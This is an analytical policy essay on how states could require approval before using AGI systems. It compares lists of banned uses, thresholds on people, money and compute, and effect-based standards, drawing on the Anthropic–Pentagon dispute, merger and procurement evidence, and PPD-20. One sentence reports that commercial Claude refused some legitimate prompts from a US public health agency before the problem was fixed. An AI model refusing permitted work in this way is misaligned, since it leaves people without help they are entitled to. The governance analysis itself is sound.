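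For any other system, the president would send Congress a proposal describing the models, safeguards, test results, authorised users, permitted and prohibited purposes, and modifications that the agency could make later. After negotiation, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill, which would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The resulting law would exempt only that deployment from the ban. The exemption could expire after a set time or lapse if the agency broke a condition. Federal employees who wilfully used AI in a protected area without approval would face civil and criminal penalties, as would vendors who wilfully helped them.

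O'Keefe acknowledges that too narrow a list would leave room for abuse and too broad a list would hamper the state, and he does not attempt a complete one. Even his four candidates raise this problem. A detective who asks a general-purpose model to transcribe an interview is using AI in a criminal investigation, so she would need an Act of Congress unless Congress had preapproved such tools. O'Keefe expects that many agencies could be exempt entirely, which would reduce the burden on the state as a whole but not on the police.

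The scheme requires consent from both chambers of Congress and the president, but one party can control all three. O'Keefe partly addresses this by proposing a congressional AI office with separate majority and minority staffs, which would give the opposition its own experts but no veto. He admits that Congress is gridlocked and unpopular, but argues that automating the executive branch without more congressional oversight would be worse.

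### A two-item list against "any lawful use"

The US government and the AI company Anthropic have fought over a list of two prohibited uses. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

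Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) raises the puzzle that, if the law already forbids both uses, a contract limited to lawful purposes excludes them and leaves the two sides little to argue about.

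The law forbids less than the words "mass surveillance" suggest. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, points out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could then assemble these records into a picture of any person's life. Intelligence agencies also use some words more narrowly than the public does. As Astral Codex Ten explains, they reserve "collecting" for searching a database and use other words for filling it, so a director of national intelligence could deny under oath that the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. If a list entry says only "mass surveillance", officials could interpret it just as narrowly.

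Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon eventually centred on one phrase. In a memo to staff that The Decoder describes, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, told Pirate Wires that it was "sort of nuts" for AI companies to buy databases and scrape the internet while denying the same to him. Michael thought the entry covered too much, while Amodei thought it would cover too little without the phrase. The dispute supports using specific wording, because the two seem to have agreed on what the phrase covered and so could argue about the policy itself.

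The autonomous weapons entry was less clear. Pentagon officials raised missile defence and drone swarms, and Anthropic sometimes offered an exception. Michael said such exceptions could not work because he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years, in remarks reproduced in The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*. In an email to Amodei quoted by The Next Web (2026), he also wrote that "there is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". Although the same gun can serve both purposes, Directive 3000.09 classifies the intended use and exempts certain weapons when they defend crewed ships and bases.

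Michael also told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to seek an exception. This would have replaced a ban with a requirement for approval from a private supplier. A commander facing incoming missiles could hardly wait for that approval. The directive's method of writing urgent exceptions in advance suits such cases better, but its drafters have to foresee them.

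OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out three red lines, adding high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit systems, to Anthropic's two. The contract permits "all lawful purposes" but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction may exclude little, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, which, as *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains, does not require manual human control of the weapon.

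On surveillance, the original contract barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Astral Codex Ten objected that this still allowed bulk analysis of purchased data. On 2 March the parties added a clause against deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with "commercially acquired" personal data. OpenAI thus obtained wording on much the same subject as the phrase Anthropic had refused to delete. But the clause prohibits only intentional surveillance. US agencies may keep data on Americans that they obtain while looking for something else, and the clause leaves unclear whether searching that data later counts as intentional.

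In addition to its contract wording, OpenAI runs the model on cloud servers with its own safety filters and has security-cleared staff involved. It says this lets it verify that nobody crosses the red lines. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude.

### The courts and the supplier's list

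On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which can bar a supplier from sensitive military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts under different statutes, and the results conflict. On 27 August the district court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and set the designation aside. The judge added that the Pentagon remains free to choose its AI supplier.

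On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the statute to cover a supplier's ability to restrict what its product does, whatever the supplier's motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, argued that Congress had not meant the statute to cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse still thought a rehearing was likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

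Neither ruling settled what the two entries meant. The appeals court did address the burden of applying them, accepting that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each of the Pentagon's main contractors. Any list trigger requires this kind of inquiry. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that operations become uncertain when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That objection is reasonable against a company's list but much weaker against a list in a statute, because elected legislators set the limits and a use that breaks them is no longer lawful. A statute is also harder to escape, because it would still bind the Pentagon if it changed suppliers.

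### What a list makes easier to check

A list lets people know in advance which uses are restricted. The Pentagon used Claude under the two restrictions for about two years, and the district court found no sign that it had regarded the restrictions as a security risk before the dispute. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, they had not slowed the military's adoption of the models. This is good evidence that officials could work with a short list, but weak evidence that they obeyed it, because Anthropic could not see what they were doing.

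Lists of named uses also help auditors. When officials have to record why a weapon is exempt, an inspector can compare the record with the design and find, for example, that a "supervised" gun has no control for stopping it. Similarly, if a surveillance entry named purchased location databases, an auditor could check an AGI system's logs for their use.

Listing specific uses makes it harder for officials to deny knowing that a use required approval. This matters most if the state penalises violations. O'Keefe would punish wilful violations, so a prosecutor would have to prove that knowledge. An official who had put an AI system in charge of troops in the capital could hardly deny knowing that this was a domestic military deployment. If the rule instead covered uses with a "significant political effect", he could much more easily deny having expected one.

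### Uses that fall between the entries

The largest gap in these lists is general-purpose advice. In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with help from Claude. Few uses of AI have had a larger political effect, but the operation did not involve surveillance of Americans or, as far as anyone has reported, an autonomous weapon. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's hard limits did not relate to current operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Given the wording of the list, the operation probably did fall outside those limits.

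A longer list might not do better. Suppose a president's chief of staff asks an AGI system how to postpone an election, which judges might object, and what each of them wants. O'Keefe's four candidates would miss this request, because nobody is investigating a crime or deploying troops, and the system might answer from general knowledge without opening a database. Drafters could add "political strategy", but ministers ask for that every day, so the panel would receive every draft speech. Forethought notes a similar gap in military policy, where no specific rules govern general-purpose AI systems, even though they could eventually command entire battalions.

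A requester can also choose a label that keeps a use off the list. An agency that wanted to monitor a whole city could call the project a pilot and rely on O'Keefe's exemption for testing. A weapons developer could have an officer press a button to approve each target that the software proposed. Even if the officer had only two seconds per target and so decided very little, the weapon would still formally count as semi-autonomous. Drafters can close some of these gaps with limits that are easy to measure, such as a maximum number of people in a test or a minimum time for each decision, but only if they anticipate the trick.

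Entirely new uses are also hard to foresee. O'Keefe doubts that Congress can anticipate the choices involved in government AI, and Michael made nearly the same point about the next 20 years of warfare. Michael therefore wanted no list beyond existing law, while O'Keefe wants broad entries and a default ban, so that an unforeseen use within a protected area still needs approval. O'Keefe's method handles surprises better, but only in the areas Congress has named, and it stops more harmless work. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because its restrictions had not been written for a public health agency. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem.

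### How quickly lists change

Supporters of lists reply that drafters can amend them, sometimes quickly. OpenAI and the Pentagon added their new surveillance clause within three days of reaching agreement. Both sides wanted the deal, though, and the original wording had drawn public criticism. Anthropic and the Pentagon exchanged drafts from December to March and never agreed on their two entries.

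Official lists change more slowly. The Department of Defense issued *DoDD 3000.09* in November 2012, amended it once, in May 2017, and fully revised it in January 2023. Human Rights Watch found that the revision, which can remain in force until 2033, kept the basic structure of the original. American agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the directive has no entry for a general-purpose model that advises commanders.

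A statute would not necessarily be quicker to change. Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models as of April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, although members had introduced bills in both the current Congress and the previous one. The best regular opportunity to change one is probably the annual defence and intelligence legislation, which Forethought recommends because Congress has to pass it every year. If new uses appear evenly over time, each waits on average for half the interval between revisions. That is five years with a revision every decade and about six months with a yearly one, which is still a long time for a system that can answer millions of requests a day.

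Amendments can also weaken a list. The defense secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09 and has up to 30 days after a change to notify the congressional defense committees, so an entry could be gone for weeks before they knew. A state could guard against this by making entries easier to add than to remove. Any one approver could add an entry for 90 days, after which it would lapse unless a majority voted to keep it, while removing an entry would require every approver's consent and a waiting period. An obstructive approver could misuse the power to add entries, perhaps by listing whatever the government most wanted to do at the time. Allowing each approver only one or two temporary entries a year would limit the damage and still let a panel respond to a new use within days.

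## Thresholds of scale: people, money and compute

A scale threshold can cover a use that nobody has named. If the law requires approval for any project that reads more than a million people's records, it also covers techniques invented after it was passed, without an amendment. The person who classifies the request doesn't have to judge whether its purpose is political or whether the ministry means well. Software can do much of the checking. A database can stop returning records after a million people, and a data centre can pause a task that reaches its compute limit until the approvers have voted.

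A threshold of scale works only if somebody can measure the quantity before the harm occurs and the quantity rises and falls with the danger. People, money and compute each meet these conditions for some uses but not others.

### Counting people

A threshold based on the number of people could count those whose records a project reads, those who receive its messages or those whose lives it changes. A project can count the first two in advance, by checking how many records a database search would open or how many names are on a mailing list. Nobody can count in advance how many people a new policing strategy will affect, so a threshold of "people affected" requires a forecast and loses most of the advantages of using a number.

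The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of the population. Companies publish their own user figures and update them at least every six months, according to the European Commission's *DSA* page. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts the number of designated services at 28.

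ChatGPT is one of the newest, and its case shows that a clear number can still leave room for dispute over which services it applies to. In October 2025 it already had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, far over the limit, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The Commission designated it only ten months later, on 31 August 2026, by which time the declared figure was 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). It had still been unsettled whether the Act covered chatbots, and the Commission eventually classed ChatGPT as a search engine. A ministry could start a similar argument by claiming that its project reads an index of records and not the records themselves.

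A threshold based on the number of people targeted measures reach, so it works well for mass surveillance and propaganda but poorly for uses aimed at a few people. For example, a project might look for compromising material on nine constitutional judges, or try to learn which of forty generals would obey an illegal order.

### Counting money

A money threshold can be based on a project's budget, the value of a contract or the damage a use might cause. US merger law uses the value of a deal. Under the 2026 figures in DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*, a buyer may have to notify the government if it will end up holding more than $133.9 million of the other company's shares or assets. Up to $535.5 million, notification also depends on how large the two companies are. Crossing the threshold means that officials see the merger before it happens, not that the merger is illegal. An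 approval trigger would similarly bring a use of AGI before a panel.

Finance officials can check a project's budget against a spending threshold in advance, and a large budget usually indicates a serious undertaking. But a ministry that runs its AGI requests on the state's own data centre may pay no market price for them. Accountants then have to set an internal price, and that price determines which projects cross the threshold.

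California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets thresholds for harm itself. The text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must publish plans for handling such risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. Developers have to predict deaths and damage to apply these thresholds, which makes them much less certain than a count of records. The thresholds also leave out most political harm, such as a rigged election that injures nobody and destroys no property.

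### Counting compute

The best-known compute thresholds apply to training. The EU's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and includes compute used for later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

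A numerical limit suits training in some respects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a compute threshold can trigger an audit before a training run begins, and that it burdens only the handful of firms that can carry out frontier runs, which they do once or twice a year.

A training-compute threshold doesn't help to sort uses, because a model's training compute is the same whether the model is planning bus routes or a coup. If a state has only one AGI model, the threshold would cover either every request or none. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the AI Act, a revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary code, and finds that none of them attaches an obligation to inference, the running of a model after training. Training compute is also becoming a poorer guide to ability. Ansari gives the example of a capability that needs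 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length or try many times. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. That would describe a model's potential better, but not what someone was using the model for.

A limit on compute per task would track scale more closely. It would apply to all the calculation the system does on one job, whether it spends weeks on a single weapon design or a fraction of a second on each of ten million people. Nobody knows the total in advance, because the system may need more attempts than its users expect, but the data centre can meter the work and stop it at the limit.

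Compute measurements are only as trustworthy as whoever controls the metering. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and restricting inference, fifteen of which rely on technology that companies already run commercially. None is adequate against a highly capable state that operates the system itself. Approvers of a state-run AGI project would therefore need their own staff and equipment in the data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that, even for training, existing regimes rely on what developers report. No government has an independent technical way to verify the figures.

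### Messages to ten million voters

Suppose a government asks its AGI system to write a different message to each of 10 million voters, using what it knows about each person. Each message takes 2,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, so the whole job takes 20 billion tokens. A model does roughly two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter, meaning every learned number that it uses for that token. With 100 billion active parameters, each token needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, and the total is:

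2 × 10^11 FLOP per token × 2 × 10^10 tokens = 4 × 10^21 FLOP

The voter messages would need 1/2,500 of the compute set as the EU's training threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter limits, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval above 10^22. The messages would need less than half of that lower figure. Some proposals also limit the speed of computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists one under which regulation would start at 10^17 FLOP per second. A cluster running at that speed would finish the messages in about eleven hours.

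The campaign would also be cheap. Developers have commonly sold the output of large models for between $1 and $25 per million tokens, which puts the cost between $20,000 and $500,000, or at most five cents a voter. The other uses in this table assume the same model, at $10 per million tokens:

| Use | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored political messages to 10 million voters | 20 billion | 4 × 10^21 | $200,000 |
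| Passport reminders of the same length to the same people | 20 billion | 4 × 10^21 | $200,000 |
| A plan for postponing an election | 100,000 | 2 × 10^16 | $1 |
| A long search for a new vaccine | 1 trillion | 2 × 10^23 | $10 million |

A compute limit of 10^21 FLOP would cover the political messages, but the passport reminders and the vaccine would also have to go to the panel. The election plan would still be 50,000 times too small to reach the limit. The government could also cut its campaign's compute to 4 × 10^17 FLOP by writing a thousand versions and sending each to ten thousand similar voters, though the messages would probably be somewhat less persuasive.

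A limit on recipients would catch both versions of the campaign, since both reach 10 million people. It is therefore better to count people for propaganda, although the passport reminders would need an exemption by category. Compute thresholds suit uses whose danger comes from sustained effort, such as designing weapons or improving the AI system itself. Davidson and colleagues suggest a threshold of this kind, with large AI research projects needing more signatures.

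### What happened when the merger threshold rose

American mergers provide good evidence of what people do below a threshold. Congress began requiring companies to notify the government of large mergers in 1976, after companies had learned to merge quietly and fight the lawsuit later, when separating the businesses was no longer practical. In 2001 an amendment raised the minimum deal size for notification from $15 million to $50 million. The amendment did not change which mergers were illegal, and officials could still challenge a small merger if they heard about it.

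Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, treated the change as a natural experiment. He compared deals that it exempted with larger deals that still needed notification and, within each group, mergers between competitors with other mergers. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply in that group. A general boom would have raised both kinds of merger in both groups. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) puts the increase at 324 mergers a year, involving companies with about $53 billion in revenue over ten years. Leaving out deals above $150 million, which may be a poor comparison for small ones, barely changed the estimates.

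One objection is that more mergers need not mean more harm. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the threshold changed behaviour but notes that the industry categories in the data are far broader than real markets, so two companies counted as competitors may never compete for a customer. There were also too few blocked mergers, 13 a year before the change and 9 a year after it, to show whether enforcement had weakened.

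Wollmann's later study of kidney dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers much of this, at least for one industry. It covers about 4,000 changes of ownership at American clinics from 1996 to 2017, roughly half of them exempt from notification. When companies had to report a merger that would have left a local market highly concentrated, the authorities forced sales in up to about 90 per cent of cases. They almost never did so for exempt mergers, even those that created a monopoly. After exempt mergers that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86 per cent. Wollmann estimates that full notification would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits for $10 million in extra government costs, excluding companies' own costs.

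The threshold failed here because it measured the size of the business and ignored whether patients had alternatives. A $4 million clinic is tiny, but it may be the only alternative within reach of a patient who needs treatment several times a week. A limit on the number of people whose records can be searched could fail in the same way, because a search of 5,000 people is small nationally but could cover every journalist and opposition organiser in a city.

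Thresholds can also affect what people disclose. Wollmann examined more than 123,000 mergers in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* and found that the main commercial database had no price for about 60 per cent of them. After 2001, deals without a published price grew by nearly 50 per cent relative to the rest, which suggests that companies kept quiet to avoid attention. An AGI project could prevent this by logging requests below the threshold as fully as those above it.

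### Contracts just under the limit

Officials, who would make the requests to a state's AGI system, also respond to thresholds. Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, studied US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. For contracts above a set value, officials needed a formal evaluation plan and a team to score the bids, and losing bidders could protest. Below that value, informal quotations were enough. The government raised the limit from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of the 2011 fiscal year. Contracts clustered just below $100,000 before the change and just below $150,000 after it.

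Carril found little sign that officials were splitting large purchases to stay under the limit, which the regulations forbid. Splitting a purchase with one supplier takes at least two contracts, yet the pile of contracts just under the limit was almost the same size among offices that had bought only once from a given supplier that year. If splitting had been common, raising the limit should also have reduced the number of contracts, but the number rose. Carril used contracts far from the limit to estimate what would have happened without the change, and concluded that the higher limit produced over 4,000 extra contracts a year, worth $546 million. Officials had apparently been trimming some purchases to fit under the old limit and abandoning others.

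In public procurement, the same pattern has been linked to manipulation. The Czech Republic let public bodies choose which companies could bid for contracts below certain values, and Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of procurement contracts*, found contracts bunching under the new limits. Their working paper reports that companies with anonymous owners became three times as likely to win a contract just below a limit. Across the EU, Tas (2019), in *Bunching below thresholds to manipulate public procurement*, found that 10 to 13 per cent of the authorities examined were probably deliberately keeping their estimates under a threshold. Contracts below the threshold cost 18 to 28 per cent more when the authority was a likely manipulator.

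If AGI requests began to cluster at 990,000 records under a limit of a million, some ministries might have narrowed their projects to save time, which could be a good result because they would be searching fewer people. Others might be hiding something. Auditors could not tell the two apart from the count alone, but they would know where to look. A less round limit, such as 1,037,000 records, would make clustering easier to interpret, because people favor round figures anyway. In an appendix, Wollmann counts 293 mergers at exactly $50 million and no more than ten in any of the $100,000-wide bands just around it, and attributes this to a habit of agreeing on round prices.

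The two American studies disagree about where to put a limit. Carril estimates that the government would do best with a procurement limit of $345,000, because the formal process costs about $12,800 per contract and officials acting in the government's interest handle more than 82 per cent of purchases. Wollmann would bring far more mergers under review. They disagree mostly because an unreviewed merger can lead to deaths, whereas an unnecessary procedure on an office contract wastes money. Mergers are the closer comparison for requests that could help someone seize power if they escaped review, and this favours a low limit. For routine administrative requests, Carril's result suggests that a low limit would create wasteful paperwork.

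### Adding up linked requests

The interior ministry could search fourteen provinces of 700,000 people one at a time, covering 9.8 million people without exceeding a limit of a million records per request. The limit therefore has to apply to the total of linked requests over a period. If that period is always the previous twelve months, the ministry would need approval for the second province, which brings the total to 1.4 million. A total that resets every January would be easier to evade, since the ministry could search 900,000 people in December and another 900,000 in January without approval.

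US merger law already adds up some related deals. A buyer has to count everything it will hold in the other company after the deal, so it can't stay under the threshold by buying the company in stages. But the law counts holdings in each company separately, so buying ten clinics from ten separate owners can still mean ten exempt deals. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* associates the higher threshold of 2001 with a shift towards buyers who make repeated acquisitions, among other changes. SB 53 doesn't add up harm across incidents. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the deaths or damage as "arising from a single incident", so a hundred incidents that each seriously injured ten people would not count.

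The harder decision is which requests to count together. If the system adds up everything a ministry does, routine work such as tax collection will pass any limit early in the year and need the panel's approval. Since a ministry can reword its stated purposes, the system should link requests using logged facts, such as whether two searches feed the same file or come from the same office. The total should also include every account used by the ministry and its contractors, because Ansari lists spreading queries over many false identities as one way users could evade controls on inference.

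To count people across requests without counting anyone twice, the system needs a register of everyone it has searched, and that register would be useful to anyone planning a purge. The approvers could hold the register themselves and give the ministry only the total.

A patient government can partly evade a limit over any period by spreading out its requests. With a limit of a million people a year, a ministry could cover 10 million in ten years. A longer period catches more of these cases, but it also groups together more unrelated requests.

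### Falling costs and indexation

Over time, a fixed limit on training compute can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a frontier training run would use 1/64 of the compute of one three years later, so a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. Meanwhile, Scher and colleagues warn that better algorithms and data let developers get more ability from the same compute, so models below the threshold become more dangerous.

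The EU's figure dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, but the threshold in force in late July was still 10^25.

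Falling costs mostly weaken limits on uses, because more uses drop below the threshold. Suppose the price of a given piece of AI work halves every year. A voter campaign that costs $200,000 today would cost $100,000 next year and $25,000 in three years, so a spending limit of $150,000 would apply to it only this year. More efficient models would weaken a compute limit in the same way. A limit on the number of people affected is more stable, because a campaign aimed at 10 million voters still reaches the same number when it costs less, though the system may learn much more about each of them from the same records.

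Some laws adjust their figures by formula. The US merger threshold is adjusted every year in line with gross national product and has risen from $50 million to $133.9 million, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026) shows. The Digital Services Act ties its threshold of 45 million users to the EU's population and provides for a new figure when the population changes by at least 5 per cent, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. A formula is useful in an approval trigger because it can be updated without the government's permission, and a government that wants a looser limit has to change the law openly.

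But the usual indices, national income and prices, tend to rise, so they would raise an AGI spending limit just as AI work became cheaper and the limit needed to fall. A better index might be the money and compute needed for a fixed set of tasks. Each year, auditors could measure how much the state's current system needs to write 10 million tailored messages or to profile a million people, and lower the limits to match. They would have to run the tests themselves, because a ministry that wanted higher limits would benefit from overstating what the tasks require.

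## Open standards based on expected effect

Having an AGI system write a plan to postpone an election could cost about a dollar, so a threshold based on scale would almost certainly miss the plan. An effect standard can cover it, because the standard is based on what the plan would lead to. But classifying a request before the use requires forecasting its effects, and most of the problems with effect standards come from the need to forecast.

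### From outcomes to forecasts

A lawyer's 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, criticises proposed AGI bans that define AGI as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. The author argues that regulators must act before the harm, but can't apply a definition based only on outcome until the harm has happened, and after an extinction nobody would be left to enforce the law.

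The proposals' definition already requires a forecast, because it covers systems that "could" lead to extinction. But almost any advanced AI system has some tiny probability of doing so, and regulators cannot tell from the definition how high that probability must be.

The author's remedy is to ban measurable precursors. Nuclear inspectors work with quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and the post suggests capabilities like autonomous replication as possible equivalents for AI. One commenter replied by citing the American assault weapons ban, which restricted magazine sizes and military-looking features but left more powerful hunting rifles on sale. The commenter thought the ban largely failed because many of the features it covered had little to do with gun deaths. Drafters who ban precursors also have to go back to writing lists and thresholds. Political misuse is especially hard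 to cover this way, because a coup needs things that ordinary government also needs, such as information about people and competent planning.

The usual repair is to write the forecast into the test. A use needs approval if:

P(effect of size E or larger) ≥ p

The drafters choose both the effect, E, and the threshold probability, p. They might define E as changing the winner of a national election and set p at 5 per cent. A use with an 8 per cent chance of changing the winner would then go to the panel, while a use with a 2 per cent chance would not. Officials apply a looser version, without numbers, when they judge in an environmental review whether a project's effects will be significant.

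The formula has a serious weakness when there are many requests. Suppose a state makes 1,000 requests in a year, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of a serious effect. All are well below the 5 per cent bar, so the panel sees none, yet the expected number of serious effects is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995^1000, or more than 99 per cent. If the risks share a cause, such as a flaw in the model, the average is still five a year, but there might be none for decades and then hundreds at once.

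A lower threshold does not help much. To reduce the expected number of serious effects from 1,000 unreviewed requests to 0.05, the drafters would have to set p at 1 in 20,000, and hardly anyone can tell a risk of that size from one ten times larger. At 24 million requests a day, the low estimate for a state-run project, even a one-in-a-million risk per request would produce 24 serious effects a day.

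The state could instead keep a running total of the probabilities and require approval once the total passes 5 per cent. In the example, that would happen after ten requests, and the panel would have to consider the other 990. Unlike a count of people searched, this total has to include unrelated requests, since their risks also add up. A workable version would probably give each ministry a yearly allowance of risk and make it seek approval for whole programmes once it had used up the allowance.

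A single bar also treats all effects above E alike. A use with a 4 per cent chance of ending competitive elections would escape review, while one with a 6 per cent chance of changing a single result would need it. Drafters can reduce this problem by setting several bars, perhaps 5 per cent for an effect that the next election could reverse and 0.1 per cent for one that it could not. But each extra bar gives officials another number to stay under, and they can lower a forecast much more easily than they trimmed contracts to fit under procurement limits.

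### Presidential approval for cyber operations

The US government applied a standard based on expected effect to its own hacking from 2012 to 2018. The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a top-secret directive better known as PPD-20, required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation "reasonably likely" to result in "significant consequences". It defined these as loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, serious harm to US foreign policy, or a serious economic impact on the country.

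The definition of "significant consequences" specified which kinds of harm counted. Only loss of life had a clear threshold, because the other four kinds were themselves qualified by "significant" or "serious". The directive also gave no figure for "reasonably likely", and it counted economic harm only to the United States. An operation that ruined a foreign bank might not have needed approval unless officials expected retaliation, diplomatic trouble or losses at home.

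The head of the department that wanted to act decided whether an operation met the test. A defence secretary who sincerely expected no serious consequences therefore did not need the president's approval under this test, even if the State Department expected a crisis. Other departments would probably have heard of the plan, because the directive told planners to coordinate with them. They could take policy disputes to a working group and then to cabinet-level committees, but the directive gave them no express power to overrule the department head's decision about the test. Approval came from one person, the president, so PPD-20 is better evidence about triggers for approval than about multi-party approval.

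The directive exempted many activities from most of its rules, including criminal investigations and the Secret Service's protective work. But a cyber operation in one of these areas still needed the president's approval if it was reasonably likely to have significant consequences. This is a useful precedent because a ministry could not escape the effect standard by relabelling a dangerous operation as police work. Activities that were not cyber operations, such as writing material for influence campaigns, remained exempt. An AGI trigger that copied this exemption would miss the tailored messages to ten million voters.

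In an emergency, such as an attack in progress on critical infrastructure, a department head could act without waiting for the president's approval. The head first had to conclude, among other things, that the action was "reasonably likely not to result in significant consequences". The emergency power therefore could not be used for operations that the main trigger covered. It applied to other approval requirements, such as the directive's rule that the president must consent to operations with effects inside the United States, however small.

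PPD-20 also included a way to make the standard clearer over time. Policy decisions had to include reasons and be broad enough to guide later proposals with similar risks, much as precedents do. Departments had to report each year on how effective their operations had been, but the directive did not require them to check whether they had forecast the consequences correctly.

### Delay and replacement

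President Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018. CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations* quotes Senator Mike Rounds, who called the directive "ineffective" and "bureaucratic in nature" and hoped its replacement would allow faster responses. Jason Healey, a former White House official, warned that looser controls could lead to attacks that hit the wrong target, spread further than intended or happen during a diplomatic negotiation that the attackers didn't know about.

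Some of the delay came from a dispute over legal categories and had little to do with forecasting consequences. Chesney's *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* describes a long argument over whether secret military operations in cyberspace were "traditional military activities" or covert action, which needs a written finding from the president. A 2018 congressional report complained that the executive had "squandered years in interagency deliberations". That August, Congress settled the question with a new definition and let either the president or the defence secretary authorise the operations. So even a dispute over which of two named categories applies can delay approvals for years if nobody has the authority to decide.

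NSPM-13, the secret memorandum that replaced PPD-20, let the military take actions below the "use of force" threshold, according to Engadget's *White House authorizes military cyber operations* (2018). The National Interest's *More Oversight Won’t Slow Down America’s Fight Against Ransomware* adds that the memorandum allowed the defence secretary to conduct operations without authorisation from the president or other agencies, and that the Biden administration later refined it. If these accounts are right, a single legal category largely replaced PPD-20's five kinds of consequence, even though an operation could provoke serious retaliation without amounting to a use of force. Congress could not judge the new test for itself for over a year because it had not seen the memorandum, according to MeriTalk's *Congress receives long awaited memorandum from White House on cyber policy*.

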